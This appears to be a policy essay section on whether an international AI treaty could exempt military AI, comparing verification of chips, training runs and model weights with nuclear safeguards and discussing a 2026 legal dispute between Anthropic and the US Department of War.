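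Partial oversight also builds institutions. Inspectors gain experience, companies get used to keeping records, and governments find out whether inspection leaks secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly argues that checking where exported chips are and who uses them would be useful for American export controls now, and would test methods that a later AI agreement might need.

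Euratom's history supports this argument only in part. Inspectors could quickly begin safeguarding the surplus military plutonium that Britain released in 1998, because they already worked at Sellafield. But inspection never extended to weapons in either Britain or France.

A military exemption would at least match what governments do at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it studied, and that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules.

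A military exemption protects secrets, but secrecy is only one objection to oversight. An exemption would not reassure a government that fears the other side's army. If the United States and China both had exemptions, each would have to accept whatever the other did under its own. Germany accepted a similar risk from France in 1957, but France was an ally and Germany got a common market in return.

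### Chips, training runs and model weights

How much an exemption would leave out depends on what the treaty regulates. It could regulate the specialised chips, the training runs that produce models, or the models' weights. Weights are the numbers that a training run produces and that determine how the model behaves, and they fit in a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Four questions bring out how each differs from plutonium:

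| Question | Plutonium | Chips | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, within measurement error | Yes | Only if they can verify what the chips did | No, because copying is nearly free |
| Can they track it into defence use? | Yes, if the accounts are accurate | Yes if the chips move, but not if an army rents them | Poorly, because the purpose can change after the run | Only the copies that someone declares |
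| Does defence use deplete the civil stock? | Yes | Yes, until the chips return or new ones arrive | Yes, in chip time | No |
| Is the danger mainly on the civil side? | For theft, yes; for nuclear war, no | It depends on what they run | Mostly, while companies do the largest runs | For crime, yes; for war or loss of control, not necessarily |

Chips are the easiest to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They suggest tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as usable today, but cautions that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

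Remote checks could cover some of the time between visits. One method measures how quickly a chip answers servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself, since another machine could then answer in its place.

It is much harder to see what a chip is doing, because the same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one at night. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which resembles a nuclear material balance but counts chip-hours instead of kilograms. The operator keeps a register of every job, and a verifier reruns a sample of them. The operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

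Rerunning jobs requires a computer that both sides trust not to leak the code, which rival states would struggle to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, but it does not cover how to establish whether the declared jobs obey the rules. An operator could also split a large run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres.

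The biggest difference between model weights and plutonium is that weights can be copied. Removing plutonium without declaring it leaves a shortage in the civil accounts. A company that secretly gives an army a copy of its model still has the original, so there is no shortage to detect.

Governments also have a reason to use the exemption sparingly when it depletes civil supplies. Plutonium in a warhead cannot fuel a power station, and a chip in a military data centre earns nothing from civil customers. If an army takes a copy of a model, civil users still have the original, so a government has less reason to hold back. Scher and Thiergart's best answer is strong security that keeps weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but a lawful transfer to the military would be an authorised way around that security.

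Whether the danger lies on the civil side depends on what people fear. An exemption would do the most damage in a treaty about loss of control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to make superintelligent systems reliably do what people intend before building them. If that is right, an army's system would be at least as dangerous as a company's. In a race between states, the exempt projects might matter most.

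The best reason to think an exemption would be tolerable today is that armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, so inspectors who watched civil training would see many of the models that later enter military service. That may change, since Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in future major AI projects. The exemption could itself speed up the change if a government moved its best laboratory under the defence ministry to avoid inspection. Britain kept Calder Hall outside safeguards for decades as a military station, although it supplied the national grid.

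### A training run inside the exemption

Suppose that a state exempts 150,000 chips for its armed forces. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and the army gets 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations

As of September 2025, the largest civil training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. The exempt chips could therefore have done nearly as much computation as that run in three months, without any inspector learning what they had produced.

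A large state could afford 150,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 150,000 would cost roughly $4.7 billion, not including buildings and power.

An exemption of this size could undermine strict limits like those in the draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The army's 150,000 chips would pass the approval threshold in under three minutes and the ban threshold in less than five hours.

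Operations are also an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same number of operations more capable every year. They would restrict some research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might verify such limits. Research results are as easy to copy as weights. A military laboratory could use a few hundred chips to find a better training method and pass it to civil companies, or adopt one that those companies had found.

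### Anthropic and the US defence department

The treaty's drafters would also need to know how much military and civil models overlap. Armies rarely disclose this, but a 2026 dispute made some details public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

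Since March 2025 the defence department, now called the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions because it considered Claude unsafe for either purpose.

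In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required it.

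On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case, but no ruling on the request had been confirmed as of 3 December 2026. The second designation remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

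The department's own use of Claude appears to have shrunk. Under secretary Emil Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news story. Before the ban, American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, attributes that report to Al Jazeera.

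The court record suggests that Anthropic's civil and military models overlap heavily, though their safeguards differ. The commercial Claude can detect some harmful requests and intervene, whereas Claude Gov only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. How much of their training the two share is unconfirmed. A later model, Mythos, is a clearer example of overlap. Judge Lin cites news reports that both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and NASA, the civil space agency, began deploying it. A purpose test like the AI Act's would exempt the NSA's copy but not NASA's.

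Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Its restrictions existed only as contract terms. If the developer cannot tell whether a customer has used a model in a forbidden way, an inspector at the developer's office could not tell either. The inspector could examine how the company trained the model, but could not follow it after delivery.

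Training is therefore the most useful stage to inspect, but the dispute suggests that a defence ministry might want training exempt as well. The appeals court's majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. If a treaty required developers to train models to refuse requests about pathogens, an army that bought such a model for biological defence would get the same refusals, and might ask for a version trained without that requirement.

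The dispute is weaker evidence about whether the United States would accept limits in a treaty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. A government could hold that view and still accept limits it had negotiated with China, because it would have made the decision itself and received something in return.

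### A data centre with civil and military customers

The European Commission's rules for French mixed installations offer one way to handle a building with both civil and military users. In a hypothetical data centre with three halls, civil customers use the 20,000 chips in halls A and B, and the defence ministry rents the 10,000 in hall C.

| Rule for a mixed nuclear plant | In the data centre | Difficulty |
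|---|---|---|
| The operator declares the design, with exceptions for national security | Inspectors get plans of halls A and B, the cables and the shared storage | The state may withhold how hall C connects to the rest |
| Ordinary accounting applies to civil material | The operator logs every job on the 20,000 civil chips | Inspectors need a way to test the logs |
| Other records may replace shipping documents | The operator reports how many chips move into hall C, but not what for | Little, if inspectors can check the serial numbers |
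| Defence material may stay out of the accounts | Inspectors stay out of hall C | Weights can enter or leave without changing any civil total |

In a 30-day month, the civil chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to 13.7 million, the other 0.7 million, just under 5% of the total, are unaccounted for. As with plutonium, a gap does not prove wrongdoing, because a crashed job or a faulty clock could cause it. But at the speeds assumed above, 0.7 million chip-hours is enough for 10^24 operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. A gap this size could therefore hide a banned run every month in accounts that looked acceptable to an auditor.

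Inspectors could reduce the risk by controlling the cables between the halls. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer questions in text need little outside data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections to a rate that is fast enough for text but too slow for training. The ministry could not then efficiently add the civil chips to a training run in hall C. Inspectors could check the limit from the civil side without seeing any code.

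The limit would not stop anyone from moving weights. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model would cross the cable in about 28 hours.

If all 30,000 chips did civil work on weekdays and military work at weekends, the changeover would be easier than in the French plutonium plant, because the operator could wipe the chips' memory and no powder would stay behind in pipes. But wiping the memory would also remove evidence of what the chips had done. If the ministry loaded a civil company's model on Saturday and trained it further, inspectors would find the same chips and unbroken seals on Monday. Unlike civil plutonium smuggled into a defence campaign, the model would not be missing from anyone's accounts.

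Sharing a building also carries a risk in wartime, because under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that it is unclear how this applies to shared computers and models, and recommends that institutions separate civil and military staff, models and infrastructure. Separate buildings would also simplify inspection, because inspectors could enter every room of the civil one. However, armies would lose the low cost and spare capacity of commercial data centres, and people could still move model weights between the buildings.

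### Narrower exemptions

Governments could protect most military secrets without exempting everything military. One option is to cap the compute that each state may exempt. Inspectors would count the exempt chips but not look at what they did, and chip factories would have to report their output so that nobody could build up a second, undeclared stock. The difficulty is the size of the cap. These figures use the same chips at 40% use for 90 days:

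| Largest run the exemption should allow | Exempt chips permitted |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | About 320 |
| 10^25 operations | About 3,200 |
| 10^26 operations | About 32,000 |

An army that analyses satellite pictures and translates intercepted messages would probably refuse a cap of 320 chips. It might accept 32,000, but that many could train a very capable model, and in a full year they could do about four times as much computation as the table shows. Anyone who wanted a low cap would have to allow more chips and limit the connections between them, which would bring inspectors closer to military work.

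Scher and colleagues would go further than a cap and forbid any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At sensitive sites, they would rely on automated checks and give foreigners less access. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. It is unconfirmed whether any government would accept even a generous cap. Hegseth's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models suggests that his department would resist one.

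States could also give notice of each transfer of chips to defence, as Britain does when it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards. The notice could list the number and type of chips and the date of transfer. This would need a register of serial numbers and a way to confirm that the remaining chips are still on the civil side. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* supports developing such location checks for exported chips, though it does not propose notices of military transfers. It also stresses that the checks detect violations but do not enforce the rules.

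A notice about weights would reveal less to inspectors, because it could report the first copy but not how many the army made later. It would still reveal to other states which civil models had entered military service, but the loss of secrecy might be small, since contracts often reveal as much. For example, the US Department of Defense's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, is public.

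States could also apply common safety rules to military AI and each have their own inspectors enforce them. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) supports a version of this for military AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Technical details would stay classified, but the armed forces would tell civilian overseers that an incident had happened, who was accountable and what they had corrected. The paper also recommends that countries use the same measures of human control so that they can assess one another.

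This option suits the fear of losing control of AI, because a government wants its weapons to obey it for its own sake. The inspectors would need security clearances and independence from the defence ministry. Independence can be hard to achieve, as the members of France's Comité technique Euratom come from the organisation that develops French warheads. In the United States, the defence department and cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so an independent inspector could join an existing procedure. A rival state would see only the inspectors' reports and might not believe them.

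Governments could instead negotiate a separate agreement on military AI, with its own inspectors, while the civil treaty went ahead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for researchers to help design such arms control. It gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors distinguished permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument can reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

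A limit on large-scale military compute would be easier to verify than a requirement for human control of weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes military limits among the rules its methods might check without exposing models, data or code. Those methods apply to thousands of chips running for months, so they could help detect a secret effort to train a frontier model, but not a small targeting program on a drone. Trump and Xi's reported promise in Shenzhen concerns human involvement in military decisions, so a limit on military training would need a new negotiation.
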